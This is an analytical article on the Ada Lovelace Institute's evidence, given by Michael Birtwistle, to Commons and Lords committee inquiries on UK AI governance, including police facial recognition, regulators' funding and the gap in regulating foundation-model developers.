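# The Ada Lovelace Institute's evidence to UK parliamentary inquiries on AI governance

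## The institute, the committees and the policy they examined

The Ada Lovelace Institute is a British research body that studies how data and artificial intelligence affect people, and how governments should regulate both. Its staff give evidence to select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs, peers or both that investigate a subject and make recommendations the government need not accept. Three select committee inquiries, which opened in 2022, 2023 and 2025, examined how the UK governs AI. Michael Birtwistle, the institute's associate director for law and policy, gave evidence to all three. At his two hearings in 2023, he gave his view of the AI White Paper, published that March, in which the government proposed to leave the regulation of AI to existing regulators.

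### The Ada Lovelace Institute

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, set up the institute in early 2018. It earmarked £5 million for the first five years, according to Computer Weekly's *£5m Ada Lovelace Institute launched to look into data ethics*, and pointed to the row over Cambridge Analytica's alleged use of Facebook data as the kind of problem the new body should anticipate. Eight organisations took part in the founding, most of them learned bodies or charities, such as the Royal Society and the Wellcome Trust. They also included the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI, and techUK, the technology industry's trade association. People from the Turing and techUK later appeared alongside Birtwistle as witnesses.

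Nuffield still funds the institute. *Our funders* also credits the Arts and Humanities Research Council, the Health Foundation and the philanthropic organisation Luminate with additional funding. *Strategy 2025-28* (2025) describes the institute as independent of government and industry, and so able to decide for itself what to work on. The funding mostly supports this claim, since the institute names no technology company among its funders. But the research council spends public money, and the institute ran a 2021 public dialogue on location data in partnership with a government body, the Geospatial Commission, according to a list of projects the institute sent to the United Nations.

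Much of what Birtwistle told the committees came from earlier research, including work on biometrics, the use of data about people's bodies, such as images of their faces. In July 2019 the Commons science committee called for an independent review of the options for using and retaining biometric data, and the institute took up the call. Birtwistle described the work to the same committee, by then the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in its *Oral evidence* (2023). The work included a nationally representative survey, a citizens' council on biometrics and an independent legal review by the barrister Matthew Ryder KC, which all contributed to a report, *Countermeasures*, in June 2022. When an MP asked about predictive policing and other police uses of AI, Birtwistle replied that the institute had published no research on policing technology beyond biometrics, and spoke about the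 White Paper instead.

The other strand is AI regulation in general. In 2021, while ministers were still working out a policy, the Ada Lovelace Institute convened a multidisciplinary expert panel to inform the government's position and published the result as *Regulate to innovate*. The institute argued that regulators have to treat the general properties of AI consistently while still attending to the peculiarities of each use. A legal opinion on the EU's draft AI law followed in March 2022. The institute's detailed analysis of the White Paper, *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), came out in July 2023, between Birtwistle's first and second appearances.

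### How an inquiry runs

Each Commons departmental committee has up to 11 members and examines the work of a ministry. Lords committees cover broad subjects, as UK Parliament's *Select Committees* explains, and joint committees draw members from both Houses. Only backbenchers may sit on these committees, so ministers do not judge their own policies.

An inquiry usually starts with terms of reference and a public call for written evidence. Academics, companies, lobby groups and private individuals send submissions, which the committee normally numbers and publishes. Members then invite some of them, and sometimes others, to give oral evidence by answering questions in person, and Parliament publishes the transcript with numbered questions. After the hearings the committee agrees a report with conclusions and recommendations. Chairs try to get every member to agree to it, because a unanimous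 report is more likely to win support across parties. The government has undertaken to reply within two months, though according to the Institute for Government's *Select committees* it often takes longer.

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee opened its inquiry on AI governance on 20 October 2022. By the time of its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), it had published over 100 written submissions and questioned 24 witnesses. The report came out on 31 August 2023, and the committee published the government's reply 77 days later, on 16 November, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022).

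Parliament may also debate a committee's report, sometimes long afterwards. The government published its response to the Lords committee's report on large language models on 2 May 2024 (UK Parliament, *Large language models*, 2023), and peers debated the report on 21 November. The motion was that the House "takes note" of the report (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). A motion in those words does not commit anyone to anything.

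A committee's strongest formal power is to send for persons, papers and records. It cannot use this power to compel ministers, or in most cases MPs and peers, to attend. For everyone else, the Institute for Government explains, the general view is that committees cannot enforce a summons and rely on good will and the damage that refusing might do to someone's reputation. A committee also cannot change the law or direct a department, but it can expect a public, written answer from the government.

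Commons committees cease to exist when Parliament dissolves for a general election. Their inquiries stop, and any draft report that members have not yet agreed stays unpublished. The July 2024 election, which replaced a Conservative government with a Labour one, fell between the institute's second and third appearances.

### The March 2023 White Paper

The government had promised a White Paper on AI for early 2022. It arrived on 29 March 2023 as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Ministers proposed no AI law and no AI regulator. Existing regulators would each deal with AI inside their own remits (the sectoral approach), guided by five common principles:

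- safety, along with security and robustness
- transparency, and the ability to explain a system's results, as far as is appropriate
- fair treatment
- governance that makes clear who is accountable
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and get a harm put right

The argument for this approach was that risk depends on use. Michelle Donelan, then the Secretary of State, gave the example of a chatbot, which poses different risks when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice. On this view, a regulator that already knows medicine is the best judge of the medical chatbot. Donelan also argued that legislating too early could unduly burden businesses, and the department warned that rigid requirements could slow the government's response to changes in the technology.

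The principles had no statutory force. After an initial period, and "when parliamentary time allows", the government expected to introduce a duty on regulators to "have due regard" to them. Regulators would have to take the principles into account but could judge what they meant in a particular case. The duty would place no direct obligation on the companies that make or use AI. Ministers said they would not introduce it, though it was the only new legal obligation in the scheme, if monitoring showed that the framework was working without it.

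Principles without statutory force cannot give a regulator new powers, or extend its remit to a part of the economy it does not cover. Much therefore depended on the central functions, the support that regulators would get from the centre. In a policy paper of 2022 the government had planned only a small coordinating layer, and respondents pressed it for more. The 2023 version had six functions:

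- monitoring and evaluating the framework as a whole
- assessing AI risks across the economy
- scanning the horizon for new developments and looking for gaps in regulation
- supporting testbeds and sandboxes, which help innovators get new products to market
- educating businesses and the public
- keeping the UK's framework compatible with those of other countries

Government itself would carry them out at first. A public consultation on the proposals ran until 21 June 2023.

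In the institute's first reaction, Birtwistle commended the government for engaging with the subject and welcomed the call for better coordination between regulators. But the trade site Datatechvibe quoted him as saying that the approach had "significant gaps", which left it "underpowered" for the scale and urgency of the problem. He added that it raised more questions than it answered about general-purpose systems like GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the White Paper. The criticism built on earlier work, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's March 2023 briefing referred readers to *Regulate to innovate*, its research on how regulators can inspect algorithms, and its work on the EU's AI Act.

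In May, Birtwistle gave MPs the example of police technology, for which an earlier Lords inquiry had counted 30 bodies with some responsibility. He could not see how the White Paper would improve matters when responsibility was so scattered, because he said it added only a set of principles, some central coordination and some functions related to risk. The example is a good one, but it does not settle the matter, because central coordination is meant to address scattered responsibility. His objection would hold if the central functions turned out to be weak, which nobody could know two months after the White Paper was published.

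### Three appearances

Before joining the institute, Birtwistle led regulatory work at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, according to the chair in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025). The witness list for that session mistakenly places him at the "Ada Lovelace Foundation". The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) covers the earlier Lords hearing.

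| Date | Committee | Institute's witness | Others on the panel | Evidence reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2023 | Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (Commons) | Michael Birtwistle | Marion Oswald, Alan Turing Institute and Northumbria University | HC 945, Q507–538; written evidence GAI0086 |
| 17 October 2023 | Communications and Digital Committee (Lords) | Michael Birtwistle | Florian Ostmann, Alan Turing Institute; Katherine Holden, techUK | Evidence session 5, Q37–45 |
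| 29 October 2025 | Joint Committee on Human Rights (both Houses) | Michael Birtwistle | Sarah Kiden, University of Southampton; Kevin Fong, doctor and broadcaster | HC 1262, Q17–27 |

### Four degrees of take-up

Take-up here means what happened to a position after the institute put it to a committee, and it can have four degrees. The committee may quote the position in its report, reach conclusions that match it, or credit it by giving the institute's evidence as a reason for a conclusion. The government may also act on it.

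A quotation shows that somebody read the evidence, but committees also quote views they go on to reject. A committee saying that a submission had persuaded it would be much better evidence of influence, but committees rarely record why one submission persuaded them and another did not. Government action matters most in practice, but it is hard to trace to a submission because ministers may have planned it already or may be responding to somebody else.

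It is easy to read too much into a match between the institute's evidence and a committee's recommendation, because others may have made the same argument. Birtwistle told the Lords committee in October 2023 that regulators would need more money and expertise for the sectoral approach to work. Earlier in the same hearing, Holden had said that regulators would need additional funding, and Ostmann had reported that regulators themselves raised the issue at a round table. Harry Law, a Cambridge doctoral researcher, made the same point in a response to the White Paper from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The complaint about gaps in regulation was just as common. *Hurt first, fix later*, from the legal charity Public Law Project, argued that the new framework would inherit the gaps in existing regulation and asked for a specialist regulator to fill them.

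All three witnesses at that October hearing came from the institute or from bodies that had helped to found it, but they differed on the White Paper's approach. Holden supported it, Ostmann broadly welcomed it, and Birtwistle doubted that the UK had the conditions for it to succeed. Their agreement about the money despite these differences is a reason to take that point seriously, but it also makes it even harder to tell whose evidence influenced a committee. A match between a witness's evidence and a committee's conclusions is a better sign of influence when few other witnesses held the same position.

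Some influences on a report also never appear in the published evidence. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, mentioned that she had recently sat on a panel with Birtwistle elsewhere. Baroness Kennedy, a member of the human rights committee, referred in 2025 to informal discussions with people who knew the field. The institute's role could therefore be larger or smaller than it appears from the record.

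The Ada Lovelace Institute's claims about its own influence vary. In its strategy, it lists the EU AI Act among the things it has "shaped and influenced", but elsewhere in the document it describes its work as contributing to change alongside the work of others. Birtwistle's February 2024 statement on the government's response to the White Paper consultation fits the more modest description. He credited ministers with strengthening a light-touch approach and attributed the change to the emergence of general-purpose AI systems (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024).

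## The Commons inquiry on the governance of AI, 2022–24

The institute's written evidence to the Commons science committee predates the White Paper. The committee stopped accepting submissions on 25 November 2022, according to UK Parliament, four months before ministers set out their proposals. It published the submission as GAI0086 and reported three of the institute's points in its interim report of August 2023.

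Training a powerful AI model takes a great deal of data, which favours companies that already hold large stores of it. The institute argued that this explained why certain developers led the field. It proposed a law requiring Big Tech companies to give researchers access to their data, so that a wider range of organisations could develop AI. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that the institute also wanted developers, providers (including intermediaries) and end users to have obligations for AI systems in use.

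DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, supported spreading responsibility in this way. It told the committee that responsibility should depend on where harm was most likely to arise and on what each company could practically do about it. A developer could use that test to argue that its customers should carry most of the burden, so the agreement may be limited. The data proposal was more unusual. Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation, asked for new open datasets, which would not force any company to open its own. The committee endorsed neither idea in 2023, but it listed access to data and liability among twelve "challenges" of AI governance and asked the government to address them all.

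### Police facial recognition

Birtwistle appeared on 24 May 2023, after the White Paper had been published and the committee had turned to policing. He gave evidence alongside Marion Oswald, a legal academic who also chairs a data ethics committee for West Midlands Police. The previous panel was Lindsey Chiswick, director of intelligence at the Metropolitan Police, and Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory, which had tested the Met's facial recognition software.

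In live facial recognition, cameras on a police van film people walking past. Software measures each face and compares it with a watchlist, usually of 8,000 or 9,000 people, that officers compiled for that deployment. If it reports a match, an officer looks at the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. Chiswick said the system immediately pixelated and deleted every face that did not match. She reported six deployments in 2023, with four correct alerts, no false ones and two arrests.

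Four alerts are too few to show much, because a system whose alerts were wrong half the time would still get four in a row right about one time in sixteen. The laboratory's evaluation, which used recruited volunteers, is better evidence. Mansfield told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the software made no errors when police compared a stored image, or an officer's photograph of a suspect, with a database. In live use it recognised about 90% of the people it should have, and the differences between ethnic groups were small enough to be due to chance.

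However, the results depended on the threshold, which is how alike two faces must be before the software reports a match. At low thresholds the system was biased against Black people. Oswald pointed out that at a threshold of 0.56, 22 of the 33 people it falsely identified were Black. Mansfield believed that the Met used higher thresholds. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, which the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited in its interim report, had seen documents showing that the Met used thresholds as low as 0.55 in 2017 and 2018.

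Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked Birtwistle what he thought of the evaluation. Birtwistle praised the police for submitting to it, but said the law did not clearly require them to. The laboratory had tested one version of one system at a particular setting, and poor lighting or low-quality watchlist images could change the result. The argument over thresholds supports him, because if accuracy across ethnic groups depends on a setting the force chooses, a good test result is reassuring only while the force keeps that setting.

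His other concern was the effect on privacy and democratic freedoms, which even a perfectly accurate system could damage. The main legal authority on this is the *Bridges* case, in which Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged two deployments by South Wales Police. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the force's use of the technology was not "in accordance with the law", because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to send the cameras.

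Chiswick answered that the police had learned from the judgment. The Met now had to justify each location and each category of person on the list, and the College of Policing had issued national guidance. This reply is reasonable, because the court had objected to gaps in the rules, and better rules might satisfy it without an Act of Parliament. But police guidance does not bind shops, which Chiswick said were already using facial recognition, or football clubs, which she thought might one day use it.

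The institute wanted legislation covering both the public and the private sector. Under the scheme Birtwistle described, a dedicated function within the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, would:

- publish a register of public-sector uses
- require biometric systems to meet scientifically based standards
- help to assess whether a particular use was proportionate

Ryder's legal review had gone further in 2022, recommending that police suspend live facial recognition in public until a binding code was in force, but Birtwistle did not ask the MPs for such a suspension.

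The government's Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill, then before Parliament, would instead have abolished the offices of the biometrics commissioner and the surveillance camera commissioner, both held by one person, along with the surveillance camera code. Chiswick thought fewer oversight bodies would probably help. Birtwistle accepted that there would be fewer bodies but expected the law to become less clear, since the court in *Bridges* had found the framework inadequate even with the code in place. Oswald agreed with him that simplification was not the same as clarity. She preferred a statutory framework specific to policing, with an independent advisory body to follow each AI tool from the first idea to its use by officers.

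All three witnesses thought responsibility was too scattered, and a single function in one regulator might have suited both Chiswick and the institute. They differed over whether the police needed a new law now. Chiswick worried that a law on one technology would be out of date by the time it passed, though she thought the law might eventually change to cover AI more broadly. Birtwistle thought the way to keep up with technology was to give regulators enough powers and money to adapt.

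Some MPs doubted that any special rules were needed. Stephen Metcalfe asked whether the software did anything that an officer with an extraordinary memory could not do. Chiswick replied that no officer could remember 10,000 faces. Her answer supports the case for regulation, because a power that is harmless in one officer may not be harmless when cameras can apply it to everyone in a street. Clark suggested that software might be less biased than the officers it assisted. Birtwistle called this an ambition for the technology and said that, at present, such systems risked entrenching discrimination. The laboratory's results for the Met's system at its higher settings support Clark's suggestion.

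The interim report included facial recognition under the "privacy challenge" and quoted Birtwistle's warning that, without a proper framework, there was no guarantee that it would be accurate or used proportionately. The committee did not recommend a biometrics law. The data protection Bill fell when Parliament dissolved in 2024, so it never made the changes Birtwistle had objected to. In 2025 the institute published a further legal analysis, which again found the law on biometrics inadequate. That December, more than six years after the committee's 2019 call for an independent review, the Home Office opened a consultation on a legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies.

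### Three tests for the White Paper

Birtwistle treated biometrics and the White Paper as separate problems. He said the White Paper relied on existing regulation, and biometrics had too little of it. For AI in general, he saw "a lot of advantages" in a context-specific approach and thought the difficulty would be in implementing it. He proposed judging the plan by its coverage, capability and "criticality". The Ada Lovelace Institute used the same tests in its July report, but called the last one "urgency".

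Coverage concerns whether every use of AI has a regulator. Recruitment and employment have no regulator of their own, so it was unclear who would apply the principles to software that sifts job applications, for example. In education, several bodies each look at part of the system, but none necessarily oversees all of it.

Oswald's evidence showed why this work needs someone who knows the field. She described a tool that looks for new members of a criminal gang by finding links between people, such as a shared phone number or a sighting on the same street. An intelligence officer knows that such a link may mean nothing. Once it is in the software, it tends to count against the person, and the officer who reads the output cannot see how weak the link was. A police force could not work out how to handle this problem from a general principle of fairness.

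Capability was the test on which Birtwistle was most specific. When Graham Stringer asked each witness for one recommendation, Birtwistle chose a clearer commitment on the scale of regulators' resources. He gave the annual revenues of three safety and infrastructure regulators as a guide:

| Regulator | Annual revenue |
|---|---|
| Civil Aviation Authority | £140 million |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation | £90 million |
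| Office of Rail and Road | £36 million |

Birtwistle said that regulating AI would need money of that order, whether it went to one regulator or to many. The comparison is rough, because each of these bodies supervises an entire industry, while regulators under the White Paper would be adding AI to work for which they already had staff and budgets. Some of the cost of regulating a medical chatbot, for example, is part of the cost of regulating medicine. Still, he had given the committee a scale for judging any sum that ministers might announce.

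He also argued that the spending would be worthwhile because it would build public trust, without which people would not get the benefits of the technology. That is plausible, but he offered no evidence that better-funded regulators increase public trust.

On criticality, he asked whether general-purpose systems like ChatGPT needed a faster response than the White Paper's timetable of more than a year allowed. He thought some of the risks from these systems might need international action, with each country setting its own detailed rules for particular uses.

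The institute offered less on technical standards, the agreed specifications and procedures that bodies such as the British Standards Institution publish. Birtwistle expected standards to be important, but warned that industry largely set them and that some regulators were not equipped to use them. Metcalfe asked twice what the standards should be. Birtwistle replied that the institute had not specified any, and pointed to work in government and at the UK's AI Standards Hub.

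### What the committee took up

The committee used Birtwistle's oral evidence in four paragraphs of the interim report, sometimes loosely. It wrote that he thought privacy should be integral to decisions about AI "regardless of the sector". He had said regardless of the source of the protection, in reply to a question about what would happen if the government scrapped the Human Rights Act. The committee also presented his remark that trust was "worth investing regulatory capability in" as a point about AI regulators in general, though he made it in an exchange about moving the two commissioners' work into the Information Commissioner's Office. He had made the general point a moment earlier, so the committee did not misrepresent his view, but the passage is weak evidence that his argument about AI funding had persuaded anyone.

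The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee welcomed the White Paper as an initial effort but warned that it already risked falling behind the technology. Four of the committee's conclusions relate to the institute's arguments, but other contributors had made similar points. For example, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, asked in its submission for a system that could find and close regulatory gaps, according to its *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*.

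| Committee's conclusion, August 2023 | Birtwistle's position in May | Others with a similar position |
|---|---|---|
| The sectoral approach is a sensible starting point | Saw advantages in it, with doubts about implementation | Google and Microsoft favoured a principles-based approach |
| Central coordination may need to be stronger | Saw a problem where many regulators share a field | techUK and the information company RELX wanted wider use of an existing forum of digital regulators |
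| The government should analyse gaps in regulators' resources, capacity and powers | Questioned whether regulators had the resources and powers they needed | CLTR asked for regulatory gaps to be found and closed |
| A tightly focused AI Bill should come in the next session | Did not ask for one | The White Paper itself anticipated a statutory duty on regulators |

The gap analysis is the closest match. Birtwistle had asked about money and powers, and the committee wanted the government to examine both. But the government had already admitted in the White Paper that some regulators had limited capacity and expertise, and had promised to assess within six months whether the main ones could apply the principles. The committee's main addition was the question of new powers.

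The Bill looks like the committee's own idea, as the committee cited no witness when recommending it. It recommended the Bill because the coming session was the last before a general election, a new law would otherwise be unlikely before late 2025, and the EU's AI Act might become the default standard in the meantime. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, had told MPs in July that the government could probably do much of the early work without legislation.

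The Ada Lovelace Institute published its full analysis of the White Paper, a briefing with 18 recommendations, on 18 July. The committee ordered its report to be printed the next day, so the briefing could hardly have shaped the report.

### The government's replies and the final report

The King's Speech of 7 November 2023, which set out the government's plans for the new session, contained no AI Bill. The government formally replied to the committee nine days later. Ministers were setting up a central function for AI risk, according to the law firm Bristows' *AI Governance Update*, but without the legislation that the committee had wanted alongside it.

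The government moved further in February 2024, when it published its response to the White Paper consultation. Clark welcomed the planned gap analysis and noted that ministers accepted that AI-specific legislation might be necessary in future. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step towards addressing AI governance*, he said his committee had called for the analysis. The government had acted on a recommendation that matched the institute's evidence, but it had also been planning something similar since the White Paper.

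The institute was also in direct contact with the officials concerned. Its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) with the government's AI regulation policy team includes rules on protecting the team's information, which implies that officials expected to share some of it. If the institute influenced the February plans, it may have done so through those contacts rather than through the committee.

The committee published its final report on 28 May 2024, just before the election. It named powers, coordination and resources as the three things that would decide whether regulators could apply the principles. It told the next government to complete the gap analysis and act on the findings. The committee called the £10 million that ministers had announced to help regulators respond to AI "clearly insufficient".

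The £10 million for all the regulators together is less than a third of the annual revenue of the Office of Rail and Road, the smallest of Birtwistle's three examples. The committee instead compared the sum with the UK revenues of leading AI developers. Birtwistle and the committee agreed that regulators needed much more money, but the committee's summary did not credit the institute with the argument or set a figure of its own.

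The committee had become more cautious about legislation. In 2023 it had wanted a Bill in the next session, but now it advised the next government to be ready to legislate if existing powers and developers' voluntary commitments proved insufficient. In its summary, the committee described access to data as a prerequisite for a healthy AI industry, but did not include the institute's proposal to compel companies to provide it. On privacy, it called for data protection rules that kept pace with AI and struck the right balance, but not for the institute's proposed biometrics law with a regulator to enforce it. The committee did want more testing of what AI models produce, since their inner workings may be impossible to explain. The National Physical Laboratory had tested the Met's software this way, but Birtwistle had objected that no law required police to do such testing.

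A Labour government replied on 10 January 2025, more than seven months later. Ministers agreed that AI-specific legislation was necessary and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). As worded, this commitment was firmer than the committee had asked for. But Labour had made almost the same promise in its 2024 election manifesto, so ministers were probably restating party policy.

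## The Lords inquiry on large language models, 2023–24

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened its inquiry in July 2023, a few weeks after the consultation on the White Paper closed. It asked what the UK should do about large language models over the next one to three years. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They are one kind of foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which other companies build their own products. The White Paper made each regulator responsible for its own part of the economy. Birtwistle's main argument to the committee was that a model used across the whole economy does not fit that plan.

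### The institute's July 2023 report

Birtwistle's evidence drew on *Regulating AI in the UK*, a report he had helped to write. To prepare the report, the Ada Lovelace Institute held two roundtables with people from AI companies such as DeepMind, regulators such as Ofcom, and consumer and workers' groups. It commissioned the law firm AWO to examine what protection people would have when AI harmed them. It also used three research papers that the government's Office for AI had commissioned.

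The institute had also run a nationally representative survey with the Alan Turing Institute. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 62% of respondents said laws and regulations. When asked who should make sure AI is used safely, 41% said an independent regulator, the most common answer. These results show wide support for regulation, but they don't establish whether a government should create a new regulator or rely on existing ones.

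The 18 recommendations follow the three tests that Birtwistle had described to MPs in May. On coverage, the institute asked ministers to say who would apply the White Paper's principles where no regulator was clearly responsible, and suggested a "backstop regulator" as one possibility. It also proposed trialling an AI ombudsman to handle complaints that people could not take elsewhere. On capability, it wanted more money and a common set of legal powers for regulators, and clearer law on who is liable when AI causes harm. Regulators could use some of these powers on developers before their products reached the market.

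The recommendations for urgent action were mostly about foundation models. The institute expected the first version of the government's framework to be ready in mid-2024, by which time companies would already have put new and risky models into everyday products. It asked ministers to set aside parliamentary time for legislation and to start requiring developers to report on their models, including the training data and the results of internal audits. Apart from a comparison for regulators' funding, the institute said little about what its proposals would cost.

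The institute wrote that its 2021 report, *Regulate to innovate*, contained recommendations the government had already adopted, and gave as examples the central functions and a set of statutory rules covering every sector. The second example is wrong because the White Paper's principles had no statutory force, as the institute itself explained a few pages later.

It is unclear whether the institute also sent the committee a written submission. The committee accepted written evidence until 5 September 2023, according to UK Parliament. The list of witnesses in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) marks the institute as having given both oral and written evidence, but the institute is the only organisation with that mark and no submission number. Either the mark is a mistake or the committee received something it did not number.

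Members had read some of the institute's work. At the hearing, Lord Kamall cited "evidence" from the institute that the government had set itself a harder task than legislators in other countries, and Birtwistle explained that the comparison was with the EU. In its report, the committee cited the institute only for Birtwistle's oral evidence and a blog post about the three tests.

### The upstream gap

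Birtwistle gave oral evidence on 17 October 2023, two weeks before the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that the "big gap" in the government's approach was that regulators could not look upstream, meaning at the companies that develop and host foundation models. The White Paper dealt mainly with downstream organisations, which build on or use those models.

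His example was a medical device that relies on a foundation model. Suppose that another company uses the same model to sift job applications. The problem then arises in four steps:

1. The developer makes choices when it trains the model, such as which data to use. A flaw that results, such as a tendency to treat some groups of people worse, can appear in both products.
2. Most regulators have powers over the organisations that use AI in their own field, and cannot reach the developer at all.
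3. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is an exception. Birtwistle described it as a regulator that works from the evidence for a product's safety and can look all the way up the chain. It can therefore tell the developer that the model must not discriminate when it is part of a medical device.
4. The MHRA's powers stop at medical devices. It cannot make the developer correct the model for the recruitment company, or for anyone else who uses it.

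So even a regulator that found the flaw and had the power to act could protect only people in its own field. A developer might correct the model for everyone, since keeping a separate version for medical devices costs money. But the developer would decide, and Birtwistle expected most of these developers to be a small number of companies based outside the UK.

The gap is clearer for a problem like accuracy than for discrimination. The Royal Academy of Engineering told the committee that no regulator was directly responsible for accuracy, whereas equality law already applies to every sector. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces that law, told the committee that it could act along the whole chain. The committee noted that in practice the commission might have to get its information about a model from a company in the middle of the chain. The commission also had no specialists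 in AI governance and too little money to pursue legal remedies.

Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute described the same problem in finance. The Financial Conduct Authority can hold a bank responsible for its customer service chatbot, but the company that developed the underlying model is usually outside the authority's remit. The bank may be unable to find out how the developer built the model or what data went into it. Regulators that cover every sector, such as the Competition and Markets Authority, can reach developers, but each deals only with its own kind of issue. Ostmann concluded that some problems at the development stage might not fall under any regulator. He suggested that developers should at least have to disclose or report certain information.

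### Birtwistle's other proposals

Some downstream organisations have no regulator either. Birtwistle had given MPs the example of recruitment, and he now added central government departments that administer benefits and tax. Baroness Harding asked whether a body like the National Cyber Security Centre, which works across every sector without regulating any of them in detail, might be a model. Birtwistle found the comparison interesting, but said the institute had no position on whether a new body, the central functions or existing regulators should do the missing work.

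Leaving this open was reasonable, because an existing regulator with powers over developers might close the upstream gap, while a new body without those powers would not. But it meant he could not tell the committee which institution should receive the powers he wanted.

Birtwistle was more definite about the proposed duty to "have due regard" to the White Paper's principles. He called it "very minimalistic" and said that some regulators privately doubted it would affect their decisions. A regulator could comply by showing that it had thought about the principles, whatever it then did. He suggested that regulators should also have to report to Parliament, with objectives that members could use to measure their progress.

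On funding, he repeated the comparison with safety regulators he had made to MPs, and put their budgets at tens of millions of pounds a year. Katherine Holden of techUK, whose members include many of the companies that would face the new rules, agreed this was about the right range.

The institute was also about to publish a study of the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires companies to meet certain conditions before they can sell a new medicine. Birtwistle offered the committee an advance copy. He thought there was much to learn from how the agency regulated products as complex as AI, with later effects as hard to foresee. Under a similar system for AI, a developer would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, so a regulator would not need to wait for harm to appear in one sector.

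An obstacle is that AI has no established trials like those in medicine. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, later told the committee that no tests for AI yet came close to even the first stage of a drug trial. A regulator could still demand whatever evidence existed, but its approval would mean much less than approval of a drug.

Birtwistle saw a use for voluntary commitments until legislation took effect. He expected companies at the Bletchley summit to promise to share information and have their models evaluated, and he wanted those promises to become the basis of a legal framework. Even a Bill published the next day, he said, would probably take months or years to come into force. Companies were already adding language models to search engines and office software, and he argued that a technology is much harder to regulate once people and businesses depend on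 it.

### Where techUK and the Turing disagreed

After consulting techUK's members, Holden reported that many regulators already had sufficient powers over large language models, though some lacked the capacity to use them. She mentioned that the Information Commissioner's Office had recently taken preliminary enforcement action over a chatbot from Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Before anyone gave regulators more powers, she wanted a central review of which risks were new and which existing law already covered.

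Birtwistle replied that Holden was right about perhaps five or six regulators, mainly those that deal with digital companies, but that dozens of others did not have such powers. This answers Holden's general claim, because the White Paper relied on all the regulators and her example came from one of the best-equipped. Her case for a review is stronger, since neither witness could list the powers each regulator lacked.

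The Alan Turing Institute (2023) had sent the committee written evidence in September, bringing together the views of its researchers. At the hearing, Ostmann said that the White Paper's main argument, that risk depends on use, still held for large language models. But he said regulators' powers varied widely. Some could not make their own rules, some had little power to demand information, and some had to go to court to enforce anything. He wanted a change in the law to help regulators share what they learned from investigations.

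Besides agreeing about money, the three witnesses all saw advantages in regulating AI close to where people use it and thought that independent checks on AI systems, such as audits, would be important. None of them objected to making the central functions independent of ministers. Holden wanted these functions to report almost directly to Parliament, Birtwistle saw few disadvantages in independence, and Ostmann said regulators themselves had asked for it when the Turing interviewed them.

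### The committee's conclusions

The committee published its report on 2 February 2024, after hearing from 41 witnesses. It supported the White Paper's overall approach, but thought ministers were carrying it out too slowly and had focused too narrowly on the most extreme risks.

| Subject | Committee's position | How the three witnesses compare |
|---|---|---|
| Central functions | Ministers should give priority to resourcing the teams that support regulators | All three wanted this |
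| Regulators' powers | The main regulators should have standard powers to gather information and conduct audits, with meaningful penalties for serious wrongdoing | Close to Birtwistle and Ostmann; Holden wanted a review first |
| Liability | The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, should review who is liable along the supply chain | The institute had asked in July for clearer law |
| Safety testing | The most powerful and risky models should face mandatory tests | Close to Birtwistle, who wanted voluntary commitments to lead to law |
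| New regulator | Did not ask for one | Holden and Ostmann preferred existing regulators; Birtwistle had no position |
| New legislation | Extensive legislation on language models alone would be premature | Closest to Holden |

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited the institute and techUK together for the view that the teams carrying out the central functions were key to the White Paper's success and needed to be well resourced. Holden had made those points. Birtwistle had said he agreed with almost everything the other two witnesses said, and had then talked about funding for regulators. The committee found that the teams had 23 staff, and that in November 2023 regulators still did not know how the teams would work. It did not recommend making the teams independent of ministers, although all three witnesses had been open to it.

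The committee also wrote to ten regulators to ask about their staff. Ofcom had 60 data scientists and machine learning experts. The MHRA, which Birtwistle had cited as a regulator able to look upstream, had the equivalent of one and a half full-time specialists in AI governance and two data scientists. These replies are better evidence on capacity than anything the witnesses had offered, and they support Birtwistle's point that most regulators were unlike the few large digital ones. But the committee did not say how much money regulators needed.

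In its discussion of liability, the committee cited Birtwistle's argument that the White Paper focused on the use of AI and that regulators had little capacity to deal with problems at their source. Other witnesses disagreed about who should be responsible. Microsoft argued that developers could not reduce the risks of downstream uses they knew little about. Zoë Webster of BT worried that BT would be accountable for a model without knowing what data had gone into it or how the developer had tested it. The committee concluded that developers bore some responsibility, but that it was unclear how much. The idea of asking the Law Commission came from John McDermid, an expert on safety-critical systems.

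A review of liability would not have closed the gap Birtwistle described. Birtwistle wanted a regulator to be able to act on a developer before anyone was harmed, whereas liability law decides who pays afterwards. The prospect of paying may still make a developer more careful.

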